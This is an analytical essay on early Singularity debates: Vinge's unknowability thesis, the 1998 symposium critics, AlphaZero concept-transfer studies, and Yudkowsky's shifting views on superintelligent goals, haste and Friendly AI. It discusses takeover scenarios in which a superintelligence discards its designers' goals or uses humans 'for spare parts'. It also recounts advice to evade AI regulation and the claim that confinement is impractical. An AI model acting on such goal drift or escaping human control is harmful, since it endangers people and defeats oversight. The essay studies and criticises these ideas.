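| Everyday physics | The world of solid objects | It wastes matter that could compute: a basketball in flight uses septillions of potential computing elements to work out one simple integral |
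| Game theory | Social emotions, and through them most of society | Superintelligences might not compete at all, or might do so in ways too simple to need attention or too complex to resemble society |

He thought nearly everything else in human life rests on these three, so even a small change to one of them would grow as its effects spread upwards.

The rule about the blank-slate AI is useful whether or not the three predictions are right. Someone who expects people to have jobs after the Singularity, for example, would have to explain why anything would still need human labour. The claim that a machine needs energy passes the test, because it assumes nothing about human life and an AI could follow the argument for it. Yudkowsky's own three predictions also have to pass, and if they do, people can know something about the later world. The simplicity barrier therefore rules out careless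 arguments about that world, but not all arguments.

The physics in his table is also less radical than it sounds. Turning a basketball into a computer changes what its matter does but not the laws of physics. The computer would still use energy and give off heat, and its signals could not travel faster than light. The critic Damien Broderick, writing for Hanson's symposium, speculated that nothing in human history might offer any guidance after the Singularity except perhaps "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". Game theory was one of the three foundations that Yudkowsky expected to vanish. Broderick was right about the mathematics, because the theorems of game theory apply to any agents whose goals conflict. Yudkowsky had a better case about the jealousy, loyalty and shame that evolution gave human competitors.

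The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would want to rebuild the world. But it might have no reason to tear things down, even if it could do so easily and had no reason to leave them alone. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that something would preserve people just as they are, but said they would then be behind a Zone Barrier and not part of the Singularity. This makes his claim partly true by definition, because any place where the foundations of human life survived would count as outside the Singularity.

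That left people who chose to become more intelligent themselves. Sceptics would ask why anyone should want to change so much that their personality disappeared. Yudkowsky replied that greater intelligence would wear away the emotions behind this reluctance, and he doubted that hope and fear could survive in a mind that knew the exact probability of every statement. But roulette players can work out their exact chances and still hope to win. Knowing a probability removes mistaken hopes, but it doesn't have to stop a person from caring about the result.

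He concluded that the Singularity is "beyond our comprehension", but he limited the claim to minds that were either efficient or working on problems that required superhuman intelligence. He also limited it to their internal processes, not necessarily their goals. He admitted that this was a lot of caveats and said he thought all of them improbable.

### The critics and Vinge's reply

Sullivan and Yudkowsky were among the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea for Robin Hanson's online symposium. Hanson allowed each of them 1,500 words and had the comments online by 17 August (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). In his introduction, he wrote that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine a single claim closely, so he had asked only about Vinge's version.

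The commenters concentrated on the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, which Vinge had not expected them to attack. In earlier conversations, he wrote, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. This group mostly accepted that it could be done.

Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that people combined under the name "Singularity": very fast progress, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He thought the first two could be true without the third. He argued that unpredictability was a very strong claim because it meant that people could not know about the later world, not merely that they didn't. Someone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell what effect any present action would have.

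Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he expected that people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought that people might foresee much more if they knew what a superintelligence's creators wanted, which assumes that the creators' values would last. The first prediction also depends on goals, because a superintelligence would have to want more matter or energy than it could find at home.

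Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge about one kind of ignorance. Someone might know that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to imagine how that pleasure would feel. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But he did not think this would prevent people from usefully predicting what posthumans would do.

Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, not because they are lower on a single scale of intelligence. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and restricted ones, and Hanson counted people among the general ones. People might need new concepts to understand new minds, but he saw no reason they could not develop those concepts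 or learn them from someone else. As an example, he cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

This argument is better than Sullivan's because it relies on language and abstract thought, not merely on the ability to follow rules. But Hanson weakened it by saying that even "really stupid" computer programs could understand almost anything people explained to them in enough detail. Those programs could store a statement and draw conclusions from it, which falls short of understanding in Yudkowsky's sense.

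Hanson made another reply to the complexity barrier, although he wrote it for Vinge: each person can handle only so much complexity, but humanity as a whole has no such limit, and groups already manage systems that no member understands. Sullivan developed the same thought during the open discussion in September. He had heard that no one person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he concluded that companies were already superhuman minds of a sort. A chief executive has an ordinary human brain but makes decisions using information that thousands of other people have prepared.

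The aircraft is weaker evidence than it seems that a group of people could understand a superhuman design. Engineers can divide the work of understanding a 747 because other engineers designed it in parts, each of which makes sense to some specialist. A superhuman designer would not need to divide its design this way. If the design made sense only as a whole, adding more people would not help, because none of them could understand the whole.

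The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" means. He did not think a prediction had to be certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The future would be completely unpredictable only if people had no reason to consider any outcome more likely than another, and Nielsen found that claim ridiculous.

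Nielsen recommended looking for things that even a dominant AI could not do. Relativity almost certainly rules out signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Computer scientists had also proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The last two examples show that people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about society, which is what most people would want to know about.

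Vinge recalled once suggesting, possibly through a character in a story, that after the Singularity people might attain any goal they could state, if they could measure success objectively. But he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain.

Max More argued from economics that the old rules would continue to apply. A superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so its effects would spread gradually. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is most convincing for the early period, when such minds would still depend on human institutions. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point, and Vinge answered that superhuman minds would probably soon have an infrastructure of their own. Vinge told More that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer.

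Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, suggested that whether events are understandable depends on the observer. For most people, he wrote, civilization was already too complicated to predict, so their Singularity had arrived. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon is in a different place for each observer. Sullivan's thesis allows for this, since it is about what an open-minded person could understand with enough time, and a person without that time would be just as lost as one who lacked the ability.

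Vinge conceded much in his replies but did not abandon his view. He called unknowability a conjecture and defended only the weaker, relative version. He told Hanson, who had argued that human cognition is general enough, that he did not have "any killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible.

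On that view, he explained, the self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of the whole, and the same might be true of a superhuman mind. Such a mind would coordinate vast amounts of information unconsciously, and would seem to itself to have extraordinarily good intuition. The part that made the decisions might not be much deeper than a person. This resembles Sullivan's company, where a human executive heads a superhuman organization. People might be able to talk with such a mind and follow its reasons without being able to check the intuitions behind them.

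Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke admirers who treated "unknowable" as a reason to stop thinking. Vinge did not rebuke them directly, but he said that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and almost inevitable. Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and that this was a reason to be careful. He pointed out that many successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true, but added that sometimes both are.

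By 16 September, Hanson was exasperated. He wrote "O.K. Uncle" to the list and said Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come when superhumans did. That was a little harsh, because Vinge was still making a claim about understanding, although it had become a matter of degree and neither man proposed a way to measure it. When Max More and Natasha Vita-More included Hanson's symposium in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), they printed comments by eight of the thirteen contributors and left out Sullivan and Yudkowsky.

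### Chess concepts that people had not thought of

In 1998 nobody could test these arguments on a mind that had taught itself a whole field and surpassed people in it. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, later made a limited test possible. It became much stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read out of AlphaZero's neural network, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play or think like a person. This supports Sullivan's view, since two very different learners arrived at some of the same ideas.

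Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the ideas that people did not share. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and the researchers represented a concept as a vector *v*, a direction in the space of those numbers. They compared the program's preferred sequences of moves with worse ones it had considered and rejected. They required *v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻* at every step, where *z⁺* is the network's list of numbers at that step in the preferred sequence and *z⁻* is the list at the same step in a rejected one. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they looked for the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, to leave out irrelevant detail.

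They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were new and could be learned. To test for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters and kept concepts that carried information found only in AlphaZero's. To test whether a concept could be learned, they tried to teach it to another AI that did not yet have it. This second test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, according to the earlier version of the paper (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*).

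Four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles, first solving some without help, then studying examples that showed AlphaZero's moves, and finally solving new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to press an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to begin a slow plan to move its pieces to the other side of the board.

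| Grandmaster | Correct before the lessons | Correct after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests were small. Judging by the percentages, the first three players seem to have had 12 puzzles each and the fourth 16. If so, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player gained only one. There was no untaught group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice. Schut and colleagues say only that their results "suggest" an improvement, and add that the players' comments showed that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

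If the gain is real, it counts against the idea that people can't learn what a superhuman mind has discovered for itself. The new concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that broke the usual principles of good play. This resembles Sullivan's picture of further branches on a shared tree. The researchers found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, but the players could learn them from examples.

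How the concepts were selected limits what the study can show about Yudkowsky's barrier. A concept too complicated for another AI to learn would have failed the teachability test, so no grandmaster would have seen it. The 97.6% figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could not understand, because many of the rejected vectors may not have represented any useful idea. Chess is also a favourable case for teaching, since AlphaZero and the grandmasters share a small board and fixed rules, and the grandmasters were among the best players alive.

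Experts have also read and assessed AI-written mathematics. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

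Evidence from another chess program points the other way. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% (guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50%). The network's best play therefore seems to depend on something other than the standard human concepts. People might still be able to learn what that is; the concepts that the four grandmasters studied also came from the late layers of a network.

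## What Yudkowsky said about the goals of superhuman minds

A grandmaster who can't follow AlphaZero's plan still knows its goal is to win at chess, because its designers trained it to do that. Yudkowsky expected superhuman minds, which he called Powers, to find their own aims. If people could not model such minds at all, they would have no grounds for saying what the minds would want, and anyone who believed this should have left the question open. Yudkowsky answered it several times between 1996 and 2001, and his answers changed.

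### From "of course" to spare atoms

In his post of 2 December 1996, Yudkowsky answered "of course" to the question of whether the Powers would be ethical.

Yudkowsky offered no argument for this claim. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he recalled that he had not known what procedure would show whether an action was right, but had thought that a superintelligence was "bound to come up with the right answer". He had avoided asking where it would get a method for discovering morality if its programmers had none to give it. The claim also assumes that a mind that knows what is right will do it, though people often do things they know are wrong.

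By September 1998, Yudkowsky conceded that even ethical Powers might take people apart for spare atoms. He had previously believed that they would erase humanity only if its survival threatened them, but in his post of 7 September he accepted that "simple efficiency may require it". In "Singularity Analysis", which he announced the same day, he admitted that when he called the Powers ethical he "hadn't the faintest idea" what the word meant.

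The revision removed most of the original prediction's content. The 1996 prediction that Powers would be ethical was reassuring, and a Power that killed everyone would have disproved it. After the 1998 revision, such a Power might still be serving an ultimate good that people had not discovered. Since nobody knew what that good was, nothing a Power did could count as evidence that it was unethical.

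### Interim and external goals

Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of goal that an AI might have at different stages. At first it would act on interim goals, which it holds while it does not know what is truly good. Past some unknown level of intelligence, it would act on external goals, which it knows to be objectively right. He did not know what these were, but he thought the most likely candidate was the felt quality of pleasure. He also thought this quality offered the most plausible argument that objective goals exist.

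It is not obvious how an AI that knows of no worthwhile goal could choose to do anything. In a post to Nick Bostrom on 24 February 1999, Yudkowsky explained how it could start from a blank slate. The AI considers two possibilities: that at least one goal has a value other than zero, and that every goal has a value of zero. Call the unknown probability of the first *p*, and let *V(A)* be the value of option *A* if some goal does matter. The expected value of *A* is then

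*p* × *V(A)* + (1 − *p*) × 0,

and the difference between two options *A* and *B* is

*p* × (*V(A)* − *V(B)*).

The size of *p* does not affect which option is better, as long as it is greater than zero. The AI can therefore act as if some goal *G* is worth pursuing, without assuming that one exists. It does not yet know what *G* is, but it may know general rules about goals, such as that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it. That gives it a reason to think about *G*. Yudkowsky considered this a formal result and told Bostrom, "Your posthumans will find their own goals."

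He believed that people were in the same position as the AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, wrote that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors". He was asking what it would be intelligent to do before anyone knew the ultimate purpose of the universe, if it had one. The first enhanced minds might last only months or days before they created the next, so people already alive might see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever those were. (The FAQ, which he updated in 2000, also quotes Vinge's 1993 prediction that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years, so by then he knew at least that line of the essay.)

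The algebra is correct, but it doesn't determine what the AI should do. Every possible goal has an opposite, and an AI that knows nothing about *G* has no more reason to create minds than to destroy them. Yudkowsky got round this by recommending something that would help with almost any goal, just as a courier can fill the van with petrol before learning the address. Making smarter minds would help, provided that those minds could discover *G* and would then act on it.

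Yudkowsky's two possibilities also leave out a third, that things may matter to people even if no fact about them would motivate every possible mind. In that case human extinction would be a disaster for humans, and it would not count as zero in the calculation. He had treated this case as if nothing mattered.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructed and criticized the argument, which he dated to 1997, though he warned that he did not trust his memory of it. He had thought of value as something that outcomes contain, so a meaningless life contained none. But the possibility that life is meaningless would cancel out just as well if every outcome were worth 100, because only the differences between outcomes affect a choice. He had also assumed, without noticing, that a reason that could compel any mind was the same thing as what people mean by "right".

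Hal Finney raised another objection in September 2000. He wrote that a choice requires some way of ranking the options, so a system would already need one before it could choose its own goals. Yudkowsky's derivation does rank the options, by expected value. But the AI uses expected value only because its programmers told it to, so it does not start from a completely blank slate. By then Yudkowsky no longer wanted to defend the derivation, and replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?" If an AI cannot choose its own goals, it will keep the ones its programmers gave it.

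### Why he expected arbitrary goals to disappear

In 1998 Yudkowsky had thought that an AI would not keep those goals. He called a goal arbitrary if the programmers had simply imposed it. His test, in a post of 14 September, was whether the AI could have thought of the goal "using nothing but pure logic".

In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky argued that rational goals would outlast arbitrary ones because an AI would redesign itself many times. If one version dropped an arbitrary goal, later versions would have no way to work it out again, but they could recover a goal that follows from the facts by repeating the reasoning. He added that questions of morality are questions of truth, and that truths are more stable than lies in an increasingly intelligent mind.

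Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that, at least for seed AIs that humans could design, there is a point beyond which rational goals are certain to win. Even without such a point, he thought they were nearly certain to win. He compared this to how intelligent people replace the goals evolution gave them with their own, and he mocked "futurian chocolateers" who expected their future selves to still enjoy chocolate.

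In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) tested the argument on two imaginary AIs that differed only in their goals. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximizing joy, and nothing in its memory explains why. Yudkowsky's AI is looking for the true good and has reason to think that pleasure is connected with it. Both have precautions such as "Don't harm humans", and at first they make nearly identical choices.

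Then each AI redesigns the part of itself that handles goals. Yudkowsky had realized that same day that a goal is a kind of stored shortcut that saves the AI from working out every decision from scratch. His AI can translate its goals into a new system because it knows the reasoning behind them. Bostrom's AI may conclude that its unexplained goal is a by-product of a bad shortcut and discard it. It might then assemble new goals out of whatever it happened to know, with results nobody had planned.

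The example shows that an AI might lose a goal by accident, but not that it would give one up on reflection. An AI that wants to maximize joy would judge a new design by how much joy it was likely to produce. A version of itself that no longer cared about joy would probably produce less, so the AI would have a reason to preserve the goal. Yudkowsky later made this argument, pointing out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Repeated copying may still introduce errors, which is a reason to engineer the AI carefully.

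Even if arbitrary goals did disappear, rational ones might not replace them, because there may be no goal that an AI could derive from logic alone. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why he had come to doubt that any argument could persuade every mind. A mind is a physical system, and if one system responds to an argument in one way, someone could in principle build another that responds differently. This refutes the idea that any mind that understood the right goal would be compelled by it, but it doesn't fully refute his 1998 estimate, which was only about AIs that humans could design. Perhaps people would build only minds that the argument would persuade, but Yudkowsky had given no reason to think so.

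### Three questions about human survival

Yudkowsky could not say what superintelligences would want, but he thought that what happened to people depended on only three facts about their motives. The first was whether they would need atoms for anything, or would have as much computing power as they could use. The second was whether they would consider humans valuable, and the third was whether, if they did, they would upgrade people by force.

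| Do they need atoms? | Do they value humans? | Would they upgrade people by force? | Outcome according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | Everyone dies |
| Yes | Yes | Either | People become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part of them remains |
| No | Yes | Yes | People become superintelligences |
| No | Yes | No | People live on in a simulated world, as in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, until they grow up |
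| No | No | Does not arise | People probably get all the computing capacity they want, or keep their atoms and are left alone |

Yudkowsky's rules overlap slightly. If superintelligences need atoms, value people and would upgrade them by force, then under one rule everyone becomes a superintelligence, and under another the result depends on efficiency. The table follows the second.

Yudkowsky wrote that he saw "excellent arguments in favor of both sides of all three questions", and that the arguments changed every month. He didn't list the arguments, and concluded, "I don't have the vaguest idea." His uncertainty does not mean he considered every answer equally likely. If he had, and if the answers were independent, the chance of the fatal combination in the first row would have been one in four.

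A superhuman mind is more likely to have a use for the Earth's atoms than Yudkowsky suggested. A mind that wants as much of something as possible, whether pleasure or proofs, can nearly always use more matter to get it. Only a mind with a limited goal, or with a source of computing power that does not depend on matter, would have no use for the Earth. People can therefore partly answer this question without knowing the mind's final goal.

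The question of whether superintelligences would value humans needs more than a yes or no answer. If a superintelligence valued people a little but valued the computers it could make from their atoms more, the first two answers would both be yes, and people would still die. The outcome depends on how much the superintelligence values people compared with the other things it could make, and Yudkowsky's scheme does not allow for that comparison.

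### Whether this breaks or narrows the unpredictability thesis

Yudkowsky predicted how superintelligences would choose their goals, but admitted that he did not know what they would choose. Someone can be 85% sure how a mind will arrive at its goals and have no idea what they will be, just as one can be confident that a jury will decide a case on the evidence without being able to guess the verdict.

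But the prediction does conflict with the strong version of Vinge's thesis, in which every existing model fails. In Yudkowsky's model, superhuman minds examine their own goals, notice which ones have no justification and stop acting on them. If no human model of such minds is reliable, his isn't either, and he had no basis for the 85% or for his claim that only three questions about their motives matter.

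Damien Broderick made a similar objection in September 1998. Yudkowsky had said that designers should never give an AI arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals. Broderick asked how any "limited mortal" could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that designers should still try, and should otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". This may be sensible advice, but it doesn't explain how Yudkowsky knew what the AI would throw away.

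Yudkowsky could keep a narrower thesis, that people can work out roughly what might happen to them but not which possibility will come about. He had already limited his claim about incomprehension to the inner workings of superhuman minds. Not knowing which outcome to expect is still serious, since his range from godhood to death, but it is an ordinary kind of ignorance that more evidence or a better argument could reduce.

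### The case for haste

Yudkowsky didn't think he had to know which outcome was likely. On 7 September 1998, he had written that his commitment hardly depended on probabilities between 0% and 90%, including the chance that everyone would die. He gave several reasons for being calm about that chance: every earlier generation had died, humanity would certainly die out within a billion years, and it might die "giving birth to something greater".

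Yudkowsky's claim about the percentages is right if the choice is between having a Singularity and never having one. Suppose that humanity will eventually die out without a Singularity, and that a Singularity has a chance *d* of killing everyone. The chance of survival is then 1 − *d* with a Singularity and zero without one, so having one gives better odds whenever *d* is below 100%.

The choice between an early Singularity and a later one is different. Let *d₁* be the danger from an early Singularity and *d₂* the danger after a period of careful preparation. Let *r* be the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity in the meantime. The chance of a good outcome is

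1 − *d₁* with haste, and (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d₂*) with delay.

If preparation cannot change the danger, *d₁* and *d₂* are equal, and haste is better whenever *r* is above zero, whether the danger is 1% or 90%. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds in this case.

The argument for haste fails if care can improve the odds of a good outcome. In an invented example, haste gives a 50% chance of a good outcome. Delay carries a 10% risk of another disaster but reduces the danger from the Singularity from 50% to 30%. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so it is better to wait. Waiting stays better until the risk of another disaster reaches 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 29%.

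| Danger with haste | Danger after a careful delay | Other risk at which delay stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 30% | 29% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% |

When the danger is 90%, reducing it to 80% doubles the chance of survival, so even a modest improvement justifies a very risky delay. If care helps at all, a person who thinks the danger is 90% has more reason to look for precautions than one who thinks it is close to zero.

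Yudkowsky could still defend haste by placing a high value on a future that belonged to the Powers alone. Suppose such a future is worth a fraction *v* of one that people share with them, and any other disaster is worth nothing. In the example with a 50% danger, haste is worth 0.5 + 0.5*v* and delay is worth 0.63 + 0.27*v*, so haste is better if *v* is above about 0.57. His remark about giving birth to something greater suggests he valued such a future highly.

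In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently prevents the Singularity. Read literally, this definition would not count a superintelligence killing everyone as a failure, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent life. He added that most people wanted to share the Singularity as widely as possible, and that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

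Both defences of haste depend on his theory of goals. If rational goals displace whatever the programmers put in, then time spent choosing better goals is wasted, and being careful can do little to reduce the danger. If the goals that replace them are objectively right, then a future without humans may be worth a great deal. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky recalled how he had answered people who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He told them that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right, in which case it couldn't be wrong to build the superintelligence. He had left out the possibility that some things are right but the superintelligence would not be guided by them, and so would do something terrible.

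If that can happen, the goals that designers choose may last, and the danger depends partly on how well they choose. Anyone deciding whether to hurry must then weigh the value of time spent learning to choose well against the risk of delay. Yudkowsky named this problem Friendly AI.

### The turn to Friendly AI

In 1998 Yudkowsky considered and dismissed something like Friendly AI. The last of his sixteen Zone Barriers was "weird motivations", the possibility that superintelligences would end up with arbitrary goals, perhaps even ones that humans had programmed. Yudkowsky rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned that nobody should try to bring it about, because it was "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous".

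Bostrom suggested a compromise in February 1999. If an AI was going to be free to rethink its values, he asked, why not start it off with respect for human rights? If there was an objective morality, the AI would discover it and change its mind. The proposal would do little harm if Yudkowsky was right, and it might save everyone if he was wrong. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with it as "a rational outcome of the debate", though he would rather explain the goal to the AI than impose it. He feared that an AI might go insane if the imposed version of a goal conflicted with the version it had worked out for itself.

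A month later, on 24 March 1999, Yudkowsky announced that he had "decoupled Interim Goal Systems from the concept of objective morality". The AI now had to assume only that one of its options was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" after that phrase. This made the reasoning easier to defend but weakened the case for haste, because what is most correct to an AI might not be good for anyone else.

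In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the decisive change in his thinking began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Under his theory, if nothing was right, it wasn't right to respect their preferences either. But these people would then have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their preferences. That would be a justified conflict of interest over the Singularity, and he wanted to believe that nobody had one.

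Yudkowsky thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer to live. He did not want to take Atkins's money for a project that might go against that wish. So he began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case it found no objective one. At the time he regarded this as a small fix to a sound theory.

His account leaves out Bostrom, who had proposed much the same fallback to him more than a year earlier. Yudkowsky may have forgotten, or he may have needed a reason of his own before he took the idea seriously. The account does fit his posts from soon after the institute's creation, in an Extropians list thread about why an AI would want to be friendly.

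On 5 September 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the "default scenario" seemed to be that all supergoals (an AI's final goals) are arbitrary. He thought that in that case a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". Two years earlier, he had been nearly certain that arbitrary goals would lose.

The next day Yudkowsky said that if there was an objective morality, the AI would discard its first goals in favour of better ones. If there wasn't, it would keep them, because it should not give up a goal merely for lacking an ultimate justification. In 1998 he had expected a superintelligence that found all goals worthless to stop acting, but now he expected it to pursue the goals its programmers had suggested, so their suggestions mattered.

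This is harder than the phrase "for lack of anything better to do" suggests, because a mind with no goals would have no reason to obey people. Its designers would have to give it a goal and get that goal right. In another post of 6 September, Yudkowsky pointed out that the designers of a sufficiently intelligent AI could tell it what to do but not how to do it. An AI with the goal of making people happy might therefore choose a method its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

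He also described the danger more clearly than before. When a list member asked why a superintelligence would bother to exterminate billions of people, Yudkowsky answered on 7 September that it would have no motive to, but that it might see no particular difference between people and other matter and use them "for spare parts". In 1998 he had allowed that the ultimate good might require this, but he now thought a designer should prevent it.

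September 2000 is therefore the best date for the change in Yudkowsky's theory, but his strategy changed more slowly. In 2001 he wrote a book-length design for Friendly AI. The version of *The Plan to Singularity* last modified on 25 April 2001 has a note about what had changed since the institute's creation. In it, he wrote that a private team might now build a seed AI without the open-source project he had originally planned. He attributed this largely to a better understanding of seed AI, and didn't mention the danger of giving such an AI the wrong goals. He still considered the old strategy "a valid fallback plan".

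According to a summary of his 2008 essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan gave Yudkowsky a "line of retreat" that let him begin to doubt his theory of morality without concluding that the Singularity would be a catastrophe. By January 2002, he was asking how evolution had accidentally produced creatures who look for a meaning of life instead of being content with the goals they were born with. He wrote that until people understood where the question came from, they could not even be sure that it had no answer. He added that he needed to update his FAQ.

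Yudkowsky gave up the argument for haste even more slowly. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalled that he had not wanted to slow down with so many lives at stake. By 2008 he thought that even the best reasons for speed could not justify building a superintelligence on an "interim understanding".

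## Vinge's possible outcomes and which of them Yudkowsky accepted

In his 1993 essay, Vinge considered whether people could prevent or control the Singularity, and then described several ways it might turn out. Yudkowsky gave his views on the same possibilities in various posts and documents from 1996 to 2002, not always with Vinge in mind.

### If it never happens

Vinge thought a world without superhuman minds might be pleasant. If hardware stopped improving, he wrote, people would probably see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. He still took this possibility seriously in September 2005, when he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic future (Vinge 2005, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*). His bibliography also lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

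Yudkowsky did not believe a golden age could last. His *Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out what he thought supporters of the Singularity had in common. He argued that if humanity survived another thousand years, somebody would build an AI or enhance a human brain, whatever safeguards existed. Meanwhile, other people would be developing weapons. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote, so people could only influence which came first.

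To check the argument with numbers, suppose that each year there is a small chance *s* that someone creates a superintelligence and a small chance *w* that a weapon destroys humanity. If neither chance ever changes, one of the two events will eventually happen, and the chance that superintelligence comes first is about *s*/(*s* + *w*). If *s* is 1% and *w* is 0.5%, that chance is about two in three. Yudkowsky assumed that *s* would not fall to zero, as it does in Vinge's golden age, when nobody can build a superintelligence.

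Yudkowsky also noticed that his view was hard to reconcile with a question from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had asked why nobody has seen any sign of intelligent life elsewhere if it is common. If superintelligence is a normal stage in the life of a species, some older species should have reached it and spread across the galaxy. Yudkowsky wrote that he could no longer think of any future for an intelligent species, from complete success to complete failure, that would explain why we see no sign of others.

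### If governments ban it

Both men expected a ban to fail. Vinge mentioned the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines that imitate the human mind. He thought every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a real law like this would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first.

Yudkowsky thought that attempting a ban would also do harm. He made this argument about nanotechnology, which he expected to let people build machines and weapons atom by atom. He feared it more than any other technology, but in the *Principles* he opposed banning it. If the western democracies gave it up, he thought, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He also thought that a campaign against nanotechnology would encourage politicians to regulate AI, and that AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide.

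He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what seems best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For everyone who wants technology A and fears technology B, he wrote, there is probably someone who wants B and fears A. If each attacks the other's favourite, both may lose. But the comparison doesn't work for someone who thinks B will kill everyone, because a truce allows B to go ahead, which is the worst result they can imagine. Yudkowsky could accept a truce over nanotechnology because he hoped that AI would arrive first.

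Another of his reasons was modesty. He wrote that he could not presume to know better than the people developing dangerous technologies. The same modesty would count against his own wish to have a small team create a superintelligence on behalf of everyone else.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that the United States was unlikely to impose a complete, enforceable ban on AI. He expected limits on public funding or rules about disclosure instead. He thought supporters should oppose such measures and, if that failed, evade them, and that the project could move to Australia or China if necessary. He had also dropped the idea of running the final program across the internet, largely because it would have attracted public attention and regulation.

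Yudkowsky's position had not softened by 2001. In the contents list of his book *Creating Friendly AI*, he put a minus sign beside "Relinquishment" (giving up a technology) and a plus sign beside "Selective Support".

### Confinement and fixed rules

Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology widely known, had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or binding them with rules. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and supported this with his example of the fast-thinking prisoner.

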